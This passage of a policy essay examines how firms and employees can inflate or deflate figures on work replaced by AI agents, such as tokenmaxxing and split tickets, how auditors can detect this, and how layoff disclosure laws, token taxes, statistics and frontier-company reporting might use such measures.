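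Most firms are much smaller than Meta and buy AI as part of other software, so they may not see a token count. The support department can calculate its 6,000 human-equivalent hours by multiplying 30,000 tickets by 0.2 hours, without knowing anything about the chips.

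## How the figures can be manipulated and how to detect it

The support department supplies both the ticket count and the average time per ticket used to calculate its agent's 6,000 human-equivalent hours. Its managers have little reason to distort the result if only they use it, but they have more reason once investors or regulators rely on it or bonuses depend on it.

### Who gains from a higher or lower figure

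Firms can gain from reporting a figure that is too high or too low. A high figure impresses investors and makes a layoff look like progress rather than a sign of weak sales. A low figure avoids bad publicity and would help a firm escape any tax, reporting duty or limit on automated work. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) described executives and investors as generally optimistic about AI's effect on profits, but said employers might not want to admit that it causes job cuts. The same firm may therefore want to give shareholders a high figure and a labour department a low one.

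Employees may inflate their AI use if managers reward it, or hide the time it saves if they expect to be given more work. AI suppliers gain from heavy use whether or not it is productive. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said that something is wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year isn't using $250,000 worth of tokens (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*).

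Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Token use may be a fair sign of useful work at first, because people who get a lot done with AI use many tokens. But once a firm rewards token use, its employees can use more tokens without getting any more done.

A wrong figure can come from gaming or from an honest error, such as forgetting to count a contractor's agents. Gaming means changing a reported figure without changing what it is meant to measure. It tends to favour whoever reports the figure and to start when the figure begins to matter. Honest errors can be large, but there is no reason to expect them to grow when the stakes rise. Comparing reports from before and after a change in incentives is therefore often more useful than studying one report closely.

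### Contests over token use

The clearest recent case is "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. According to a Financial Times investigation described in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun to track token use on internal leaderboards. Some employees responded by having agents do unnecessary tasks. In May, Fortune (2026) noted reports of similar behaviour at Microsoft and Meta, and said it wasn't clear whether a high rank at Amazon earned people much more than "brownie points". If it didn't, even a weak incentive was enough to distort the count.

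These accounts rest on what employees told a newspaper, so they don't show how much of Amazon's token use was pointless. Amazon's own actions support the accounts. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company closed its leaderboard, Kirorank, in May. In an October memo, Amazon told its software engineers that counts of tokens and lines of code were "deeply flawed" measures of productivity.

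The incentive soon reversed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had spent its annual AI budget in four months. According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' AI use by June. Comparing these firms' token use in spring and autumn might suggest that agents had started doing less work, when employees had only stopped wasting tokens. Limits can also lead employees to use personal accounts, which the firm's records don't cover.

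Contests that reward token use also make estimates based on computing power less reliable. O'Brien reports that Meta held one internally. Some of the 60 trillion tokens its employees used in one month may therefore have gone to tasks nobody needed, but a calculation that converts tokens into human-equivalent hours counts them as work. Estimates based on spending have the same problem, because firms pay for wasted tokens too.

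Amazon's memo says that usage figures still "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and it advises managers to compare the people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use. If the heavy user uses 20 times as many tokens but finishes only 1.3 times as many tasks, the manager should ask what the extra tokens were for. The comparison takes perhaps an afternoon per team. It doesn't show that AI caused the additional output, and it can miss extra work for colleagues. Osmonbekov mentions that the head of Shopify complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that other people then have to review.

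### The cheapest ways to change a figure

Pointless agent tasks at least cost money. Many other manipulations are nearly free, as two examples from the support department show.

Suppose that a ticket counts as autonomous if no person acts on it before the reply goes out, and that staff check the agent's replies only afterwards. The agent's autonomous share is then 50%. The department now makes an employee click "approve" before each reply goes out, which takes six seconds:

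30,000 × 6 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

The autonomous share falls from 50% to zero, although the agent does the same work as before. Human hours rise by 0.3%, which costs $1,500 a month. If the department then dropped its 1,200 hours of later checks, arguing that a person approves every reply, it would save a net 1,150 hours, but more of the agent's mistakes would go unnoticed.

A department that wants a higher share can instead have the agent log two tickets for each request, one for identifying the problem and one for solving it:

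60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 30,000) = 67%

A department can inflate its agent's share of the work by splitting each of the agent's tickets in two, which takes one change to the ticket software. Weighting tickets by time corrects for this only if someone times the new, smaller tickets. At the correct 0.1 hours each, the agent's share of human-equivalent hours stays at 29%, but it rises to 45% if the department keeps using the old figure of 0.2. The department could even report 67% to investors and zero to a regulator in the same month.

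Records of authorship are as easy to change as ticket counts. A programmer who copies code from a chat window and saves it usually appears as its author. An agent that reformats an 8,000-line file may get credit for every line. If people and agents had each written 1,000 lines in the same month, that credit would raise the agents' share from 50% to 90%. Comparing the final code with the agents' logs would reveal most of these errors, but would miss code that an employee generated through a personal AI account.

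The choice of baseline year can affect the figure more than AI does. For example, a firm might have had 120 employees in 2022, 100 in 2024 when it bought its first agent, and 90 now. It can say that it has cut its staff by 25% since ChatGPT came out, although 20 of the 30 jobs disappeared before it had an agent. Asking for the headcount in every year, not just the two the firm chose, reveals this with little effort.

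Firms can also change the figures by moving work outside the firm. Suppose the support department sends the 8,000 easy tickets that its staff still answer to a contractor abroad. The department then needs 1,600 fewer staff hours, or ten fewer employees, and the agent's share of its remaining tickets rises from 50% to 58% (30,000 ÷ 52,000). It could present this as a 10% cut in staff thanks to AI, even though people still answer all 8,000 tickets. A firm that wants a low figure can instead hire a contractor or set up a subsidiary to run the agent, which takes the agent's tickets and its bill out of the firm's own records. A firm can also avoid a provider's bill by running the model on its own machines, though it still has to pay for the machines.

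When an AI model does the rating, the firm can try several models or wordings and publish the result it likes best. Mouchel and colleagues' count of exposed workers changed by 30 million depending on the choice of material and instructions, without any attempt to manipulate it. Anthropic's self-rated index of its research has the same weakness. Employees who know that a model reads their messages can also influence the rating by mentioning AI in every progress update.

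Employers can skew a survey through its wording and their choice of who receives it. Having an outside organisation draw the sample and keep the answers anonymous prevents much of this, but employees can still hide the time they save. Randomised experiments are harder to manipulate, but a firm can stop one as soon as the result looks good. If AI has no effect and the firm tests for one after each of ten equal batches of data, it has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" effect, instead of the 5% chance with a single test. Publishing the sample size and analysis plan before the trial prevents this if someone checks the final report against the plan.

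### Layoffs attributed to AI

Payroll totals are fairly hard to falsify because tax authorities also have them, but employers can easily misstate the reason for a change in payroll. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The count at the same point in 2025 was 54,694.

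These figures count job cuts attributed to AI, and they rise in bursts. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) put the total for 2026 at about 112,000 in mid-August. The total had barely changed by mid-October, when Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) appeared, but it then grew by nearly 30,000 in the figures published by early December. This pattern probably reflects when a few large employers announced cuts, since firms didn't stop using agents in late summer and start again in November.

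The Irish Times calls the evidence that AI caused these layoffs "patchy". *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment. That result is compatible with the layoffs blamed on AI, because those cuts amount to roughly 0.1% of US jobs and a small number of large firms could have made nearly all of them.

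Job cuts attributed to AI can be hard to judge when the firm is also outsourcing work. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture, and said it would also outsource some corporate functions overseas. The affected employees' union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The union has its own interest in the dispute, but its objection points to the right test, which is whether people abroad now do the work. If they do, AI hasn't replaced it, even though 850 people in Australia have lost their jobs. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has likewise cut roles in an AI joint venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India.

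Human Resources Director reports that Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast want employers to specify in their plans what work AI changes. Employers' claims could then be tested. If a firm says that agents now process its invoices, an auditor can check payroll and contractor bills a few months later to see whether the firm still pays people to do that work. The main difficulty is getting access to the firm's contracts. The check would miss work that remaining staff do in unpaid overtime.

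### New York's empty checkbox

Many employers blamed AI in their announcements, but none did so on New York's official form. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers that file notice of a mass layoff under its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) law whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and which technology was responsible. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that in nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices affecting almost 28,300 employees, and none listed AI. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found the same in May. The reasons employers gave included bankruptcy, relocation and the end of a contract.

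The lack of reports doesn't by itself show that employers lied. If there were a 2% chance that automation had contributed to layoffs at each of these 162 employers, and all affected employers reported it, the chance of getting no reports would be about 4% (0.98^162). At 1%, it would be about 20%. The lack of reports would therefore be surprising only if such layoffs were reasonably common, and they may not be, since firms often use AI to avoid hiring people, which doesn't require a notice.

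Employers may also have left the box empty in good faith. National Law Review explains that the state never amended the law to match the form, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation and whether it has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox would mean little without clear guidance.

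Comparing each employer's form with what it told investors about the same layoffs is one way to distinguish confusion from concealment. An employer that credited AI on an earnings call but left the box empty would need to explain the discrepancy, although it might have exaggerated to investors rather than misled the state. At three hours per employer, checking all 162 would take about 490 hours. This would miss most private companies, which don't hold earnings calls. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a bill that would require annual reports on AI's effects on staff, which would increase the need for such checks.

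### What the checks cost and what they miss

Comparing independent records is the most generally useful check, because a firm can easily change one but has trouble changing all of them consistently. If the support department's autonomous share fell to zero because people had taken back the agent's tickets, they would need 6,000 more hours to answer them and 1,200 fewer to check the agent, a net increase of 4,800 hours, or 30 employees. If the payroll still lists 100 people and the agent's bill is still $15,000, this didn't happen. The comparison would also reveal split tickets if the provider bills for 30,000 requests while the department reports 60,000 tickets. Joining the records might take an analyst a few days. The comparison misses work that has moved to a contractor, unless it includes the contractor's records.

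Electricity bills are an independent check on how many chips are running. But an operator that wants to report less agent work can still classify some of it as research, and detecting that would require its job logs.

An auditor can also draw a random sample of tickets and find out who did the work on each one. With 400 tickets, the estimated share of work done by agents has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. At 15 minutes per ticket, this takes 100 hours, or $3,000 at the department's wages. A sample of about 300 tickets gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% of the records are false. The auditor has to choose the tickets, since the firm could otherwise leave out those that make its figures look wrong. Checking individual tickets can still miss manipulation through definitions. For example, if the firm splits one customer request into two tickets, each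 looks genuine unless the auditor traces it back to the request.

Approval times are easy to calculate if the software already logs when a reply appears and when someone approves it. At 250 words a minute, a person can read only 25 words in six seconds, so anyone who approves 100-word replies that quickly isn't reading them in full. Staff can defeat this check by leaving each reply open for a minute while they do something else. A stronger test is to insert replies with known mistakes. If staff approve 95 of 100 wrong replies, their approval is a formality. Someone has to write the wrong replies and make sure that none reaches a customer. The test doesn't show whether staff would catch subtler mistakes.

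Firms should write down their definitions before the first report, including what counts as a ticket, which year is the baseline, and whether to include contractors' work. This takes perhaps a few days, and it prevents anyone from choosing a definition after seeing the results. Definitions go out of date as agents change, so when a firm switches to a new one, it should publish figures under both for several months. People can still game a fixed definition, as they can with the six-second click and the definition of "autonomous".

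Finally, a regulator with reports from many firms can look for a sharp change in the number of firms on either side of a threshold. Suppose a rule applies to firms whose agents handle at least half of their tickets. If 60 firms report between 48% and 50% and only 15 report between 50% and 52%, some of those just below the threshold have probably adjusted their figures. Economists use the same method, called bunching analysis, to study how people respond to tax thresholds. It takes little work once the reports exist, but it needs a large number of firms and can't identify which ones cheated. Some may have actually limited their agents' work to stay under the threshold, in which case their staff hours should have risen.

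A sudden change over time is also a warning sign, for instance if a firm's autonomous share collapses in the month a rule takes effect. But a firm can avoid a visible jump by changing its figures gradually. If its agent logs 3% more tickets per request each month, the number of tickets per request doubles in about two years.

The table ranks the methods roughly from easiest to hardest to game.

| Method | Ease of gaming | Cheap manipulation | Best check |
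|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons for layoffs | Very easy | Blaming AI, or not mentioning it | Have the firm name the task, then see who does it now |
| Token counts | Very easy | Giving agents pointless tasks | Compare the output of light and heavy users |
| Ticket counts and agent logs | Easy | Splitting tickets or adding a click | Compare with bills and staff hours, and insert known mistakes |
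| Exposure scores and other AI ratings | Easy | Choosing a convenient model or wording | Have people rate a random sample without seeing the AI's ratings |
| Employer surveys | Easy | Choosing who answers and what to ask | Have an outside organisation run the survey anonymously |
| Providers' usage records | Moderate | Moving work to another provider or the firm's own machines | Compare with all AI spending, including servers |
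| Accounts and payroll | Moderate | Moving work to contractors or choosing the baseline year | Get figures for every year, including contractors' hours |
| Computing power | Hard to hide, easier to relabel | Classifying agents' work as research | Compare electricity use with the operator's job logs |
| Randomised experiments | Hard if the plan is public | Stopping when the result looks good | Compare the report with the published plan |

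## Choosing measures for laws and compute rules

A measure that is hard to manipulate can still be unusable in a law. Randomised experiments are the hardest to manipulate, but few firms run them, so a legislature can't require every employer to report the results. Once money or permission depends on a figure, someone will dispute it, and a court or tax inspector will have to decide who is right.

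### What a legal measure needs

Two auditors who apply the definition to the same records should get nearly the same result. The agent's "share of the work" in the support department could be anything from 0% to 50%, so two honest auditors could report very different figures. They would disagree less if the law counted tickets closed without a person editing or approving the reply.

The measure also has to rely on records that exist. Nearly every firm has payrolls and supplier invoices, but none has a record of the hours its staff would have worked without AI.

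The law must make a particular person or company responsible for reporting the figure. Suppose the department hires a contractor whose software runs on another company's model. All three companies know something about the same 30,000 tickets, and unless the law gives one of them the duty to report, all three might report the tickets or none might.

Finally, officials need the figure while they can still act on it, and collecting it shouldn't cost too much or be too intrusive. Auditing 400 tickets costs about $3,000, which is little for a department with monthly wages of $480,000 but a lot for a shop with five employees. Recording every employee's screen would give better data on working time, but few legislatures would accept that much surveillance.

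How precise the measure must be depends on its use. The department's trial put the displaced work at between about 870 and 2,330 hours a month, or 5% to 13%. That is precise enough for monitoring, which only has to show roughly how much work agents replace and whether the amount is growing, and for disclosure, because the firm can publish the range. A tax needs a single number, and at $3 per displaced hour the department could owe anywhere from about $2,600 to $7,000 a month. A binding limit needs the most precision. If the law capped displaced hours at 10%, the trial couldn't show whether the department had exceeded the cap.

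### Layoff disclosure

Most disclosure laws and bills ask employers to judge whether AI caused a job loss, and they use different words for the causal link.

| Law or bill | Causal wording | Who reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice form | "technological innovation or automation" contributed | Employers that file notice of a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| California's SB 951 | "caused in whole or in substantial part" | Employers that file notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
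| New York's AI Labor Information Act | "due in full or in part" | Listed companies and firms with more than 50 people, every year | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor's decision in late August |
| US AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | "substantially due to" | Listed companies and federal agencies, every quarter | In Congress since November 2025 |

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), covers the most. It would require employers to report layoffs, new hires, retraining and jobs left unfilled because of AI. The Labor Department would decide which unlisted companies to include and publish the data within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Giella reports that members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Since October, Connecticut has also required employers' layoff notices to address AI's role in the layoffs.

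A law's wording can change how many layoffs a firm reports. Suppose a firm dismisses 60 clerks after its sales fall and it buys an agent, and its internal plans show that it would have dismissed 40 even without the agent. The agent therefore added 20 layoffs. If the law counts only layoffs caused entirely by AI, the firm may report none. If it counts layoffs caused partly by AI, the firm may report all 60, since it can't say which 20 clerks would have stayed. Neither California's law nor the federal bill defines "substantial", so two auditors could disagree about whether a third of the layoffs is enough to qualify.

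California's legislature considered the strictest test in the June version of SB 951, which covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automation, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). Few employers would have had to admit to such a layoff. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), has a looser test and requires employers to list the job functions that AI will take over and the type of AI system. This is more useful than New York's checkbox because an inspector can check later whether people still do those tasks. None of 162 employers had ticked New York's box after nearly a year.

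The law doesn't make more employers give notice, however. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. A mass layoff still means at least 50 people within 30 days, at a site that employs 75 or more, so an employer that dismisses 49 people because of an agent doesn't have to report it. The start date is unclear. Giella gives July 2027, but the law's text contains no date, and California laws without one normally take effect the following January.

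None of these rules would count the ten people the support department didn't hire. The federal bill counts unfilled positions only if someone held them during the previous quarter, and New York's bill counts only positions "previously filled". If business had stayed flat and the department had shrunk from 110 people to 100 by not replacing those who left, it would report ten positions. Because it grew instead, it reports none, although the agent displaces the same 1,600 hours a month in both cases.

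California came closer to covering missing hires. Earlier versions of SB 951, collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), required employers to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation, with a fine of up to $500 a day if they didn't. The legislature replaced this requirement with a study due by January 2028. The requirement probably wouldn't have applied to the support department anyway, because the final text counts only a permanent stop in hiring, and the department still replaces people who leave.

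A threshold based on hours can be ambiguous too. National Law Review describes another New York bill that would require notice before AI leads an employer to eliminate jobs or cut hours by the equivalent of at least 25% of total workforce time. One auditor could apply the 25% to both jobs and hours, while another could apply it only to hours and decide that cutting even two jobs might require notice. The support department wouldn't reach 25% on either reading, since its staff work as many hours as before.

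New York's AI Labor Information Act would also collect data on how AI is used. Both houses passed it in June (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026), and its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it on 27 August (New York State Senate). The bill requires information on the "frequency and length of use" of AI but doesn't define either (New York State Senate, 2026). The support department could report 10,000 agent hours a month if it counts the time sessions stay open, or 2,000 if it counts only active time. The state's labour department would design the forms, so it could still specify which to count.

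Employers object to the work of reporting. In *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, the Business Council of New York State opposes an annual report that it calls "intensive." Much of the burden and ambiguity comes from asking employers to estimate AI's effect themselves. A simpler form would collect headcount in each occupation, vacancies, contractor hours, spending on agents and the tasks that agents now do. Officials could then estimate the effect for groups of firms by comparing those that adopted agents at different times. This wouldn't produce an estimate for each firm, but a disclosure law doesn't need one.

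### Taxes on automation and tokens

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. The most direct way to tax replaced work is a "robot tax" on employers, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed for large companies in October 2025. This tax is also the hardest to calculate, because the tax office has to know how many people the employer would have needed without the machines. It could also favour new firms. A start-up that uses agents from its first day has no former employees to count, while an older competitor would pay tax for cutting its staff to the same level.

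Token taxes are easier to collect. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* defines them as surcharges on model use at the point of sale, so a few providers could collect them through bills they already send. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2025 that the government might take about 3% of the revenue from AI use. A US bill would tax tokens to fund housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In Britain, a think tank argues that such a tax could help the public finances (McElroy, 2026, *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*).

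The main objection is that tokens are a poor measure of replaced work. The support department's agent displaces $48,000 of wages a month. To recover a 15% payroll tax on those wages, the government would need to collect $7,200 a month.

| | Original agent | Agent that searches manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 1.5 billion | 15 billion |
| Wages displaced | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Tax per million tokens needed to raise $7,200 | $4.80 | $0.48 |
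| Tax bill at $4.80 per million tokens | $7,200 | $72,000 |

At the same rate, the second agent's tax is higher than the wages it saves, so the department would stop using it or switch to one that reads less. The tax also falls on the 16,000 tickets that nobody would have sent without the agent. Each developer decides how its models divide text into tokens, so a token isn't a standard unit like a litre. A provider whose tokens held twice as many letters would halve its customers' tax without changing their work.

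Taxing AI spending avoids that problem, but the rate would have to rise as AI prices fall. The department pays $15,000 a month for its agent, so raising $7,200 would require a 48% rate. If the bill fell to $1,150 within a year, in line with the price trend that Epoch AI found, the rate would have to be 626%. Amodei's 3% rate would raise $450 now and about $35 a year later.

None of this rules out taxing AI. If the aim is to raise money or claim a share of AI companies' profits, the tax needn't follow replaced work, and revenue is a better basis than tokens because tax authorities already audit it. Some proposals are even less connected to work. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. That energy is easy to meter, but the tax would treat a chip that sorts advertisements the same as one that answers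 customers.

Ramzanali also lists equal tax treatment of labour and capital. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on what they spend on an agent, so the tax system can make an agent cheaper than a person even when both cost the same before tax. Lawmakers could reduce that difference without estimating what the agent replaced.

Governments can also help people who lose their jobs without first proving that AI was responsible. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate Democrats' bill that would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. An unemployed clerk would get the same help whether an AI agent or a recession caused the job loss. But the trigger wouldn't help young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation while overall unemployment stays low.

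### National statistics

A statistical office has an easier task than a tax office because it doesn't need a correct figure for each firm. A random sample of about 1,500 firms is enough to estimate a share of 20% to within two percentage points. Firms may also answer more honestly if the law keeps their replies confidential and nobody can fine them for what they report.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. In a supplement in the winter of 2023–24, many of the firms using AI said it did tasks that employees had done before, but few said it had reduced their employment. Repeating both questions regularly would show whether that gap is closing. The federal disclosure bill would let the Labor Department collect the required data through an existing survey, including one run by the Census Bureau, so that firms wouldn't have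 to fill out a separate form.

Surveys would be more useful if officials could combine them with AI providers' records. Anthropic has let outside researchers query its conversations, but they could get only totals and no data on business customers. A statistical office could go further if the law let it match providers' business accounts to its own confidential register of firms. It could then compare the growth of automated use with changes in employment at the same firms, and publish results only for large groups of firms. It would need data from several providers and from cloud companies that resell models.

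### Duties on frontier AI companies

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so it is clear who would have to report, and these companies keep detailed logs they could report from. But governments require them to disclose little about how much of their research AI does.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. Neither law requires a company to report what share of its research AI leads, or how much faster AI makes that research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an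 expert workshop held in July 2025, concludes that these rules reveal little about the automation of AI research. It adds that the EU's rules may not reach models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies report how they divide research spending between staff, agents and computing power, how often people review AI's work, and how far ahead their internal models are of their public ones. Companies could give the government detailed figures in confidence and publish a general version. But strict rules could backfire. Some participants with government experience said that companies already share information informally, and a legal duty might lead their lawyers to restrict it. A law could also lock in indicators that soon go out of date.

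This is a good reason to put the duty to report in the law and let a regulator set and update the definitions, but a weaker reason to rely on companies' goodwill. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its progress less than twice as fast, while its private estimate was just under twice as fast.

Recent US commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors must check. The standards could define when AI leads a research task, because the six companies' audited figures might not be comparable without a common definition. They could also give auditors access to a random sample of tasks.

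Some companies also want to limit how fast AI advances. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies could pass only with adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Auditors could measure perplexity before a model's release, and two auditors using the same test text could get nearly the same result. But a model can become a much better agent by practicing tasks without getting better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies to train models more through practice on tasks.

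Measuring the pace of research directly would serve the purpose better, but it takes longer. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, and its estimate of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace includes values both below and above the company's threshold of 2. Such an assessment can prompt a closer inspection or a public explanation, but it isn't precise enough to trigger an automatic halt to a company's work.

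### Training thresholds, cloud customers and chips

Existing rules on computing power mostly concern who trains models and who gets chips. The number of operations in a training run is roughly:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but well below California's threshold of 10^26. Two auditors can get the same figure from the developer's records, and the developer can calculate it before training begins. Crossing a threshold gives the developer additional duties but doesn't make the model illegal, so the threshold only has to be a rough guide to risk.

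A training threshold doesn't measure how much work a model does after training. The support department's agent uses about 3 × 10^20 operations a month, so a training run at the EU's threshold uses as many operations as 33,000 such agents use in a month. A model trained just below the threshold could serve all 33,000 departments without crossing it.

Customer checks are a way to track who uses computing power after the chips have been sold. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Banks make similar checks before opening an account. The cloud companies' checks can establish who rents the chips and for how long, but a customer can rent through a subsidiary or divide its use among several providers.

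The US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes such records more important. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Before the rule, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's chips abroad without importing them. An operator can follow the rule only if it knows who its customers are and how much computing power each uses.

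A government that wanted to limit agents' work could use the same records to find large users, but not to measure what their agents do. Suppose it allowed each support department 280 chip-hours a month. A department with a small, efficient model could answer 300,000 tickets within the limit, while one with a large model that reads ten times as many tokens per ticket could answer only 3,000, so the limit would mostly change which models firms use.

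A compute limit on a whole data centre or AI company would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could compare chip counts with electricity use and job logs. It could slow the growth of AI activity in general, but it would treat an agent that replaces clerks the same as one that does research nobody would otherwise have done. Companies could offset the limit with more efficient models, and firms could avoid it by buying agents that run abroad.

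Computing power is more useful for deciding which companies have to report. A law could require any company with more than a certain number of chips running agents to supply a sample of completed tasks, classified by industry. Customers would then state who used to do those tasks. An error in the chip count might mean that a few too many or too few companies report, but it wouldn't change anyone's estimate of replaced work.

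### Acting now or waiting

The best reason to act now is that useful records will be lost otherwise. A firm that introduces agents this year can't later measure how long its staff took to do the same work without them, and once a team has forgotten its old hiring plan, nobody can audit the jobs it didn't advertise. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, policymakers lack reliable data on AI's part in layoffs and hiring freezes. Delay also matters more when the technology changes quickly. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while California's study of hiring isn't due until 2028.

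Collecting data also costs the government little. The state employment department estimated that the broader April version of SB 951 would cost a one-time $1.8 million and at least $400,000 a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). Governments have long used imperfect statistics, and often improve them only after people rely on them and complain about the errors.

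Supporters of waiting can reply that a bad official figure may be worse than none. A politician could cite New York's empty checkboxes as proof that AI costs no jobs, when employers may not have understood the question. Legal definitions are slow to change, and firms reorganise around them. If a tax made it expensive to log an agent's work as autonomous, firms would add six-second approvals, and researchers would lose a fairly accurate record. A tax or limit could also stop useful work that replaces nobody, such as the work on more than half of the support agent's tickets. The measured effects on total employment are so far small enough that a government could wait for better trials before taking these risks.

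Governments have good reason to start collecting data on replaced work now, through surveys and disclosure forms, because mistakes in these are easy to correct and the records are hard to recover later. A tax or limit based on replaced work would penalize firms for errors in estimating how much work people would have done without AI. Nobody can observe that amount, and no current measure is precise enough for such a rule. Governments that want to tax or restrict AI sooner can base the rule on something they can measure, such as revenue or chips, and acknowledge that it doesn't track replaced work.

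| Use | Least bad measure | Needed check | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff disclosure | Jobs cut or left unfilled in each occupation, with the tasks agents took over | See who does those tasks six months later, including contractors | Misses jobs that never existed |
| Tax on AI | Providers' revenue from AI use | Compare with customers' invoices, including foreign suppliers | Doesn't track replaced work, and misses firms that run their own models |
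| National statistics | Confidential survey of tasks, hours and hiring plans, matched with providers' records | Keep the questions constant and audit a random sample | Still relies on guesses about what firms would have done without AI |
| Reporting of internal AI research | Share of tasks at each level of automation, with people's hours | Outside auditors rate a random sample of tasks | Doesn't show how much faster research becomes |
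| Pacing AI development | Several capability tests together with an assessment of research speed | Evaluators with access to internal models and data | Slow and imprecise, so unsuitable as an automatic stop |
| Deciding which developers have extra duties | Operations used in training | Compare the developer's logs with its chips and electricity use | Says little about how much people use the model |
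| Limit on agents' work | Chip-hours used to run agents, for large operators only | Compare job logs with electricity use and customer records | Limits computing power rather than replaced work |
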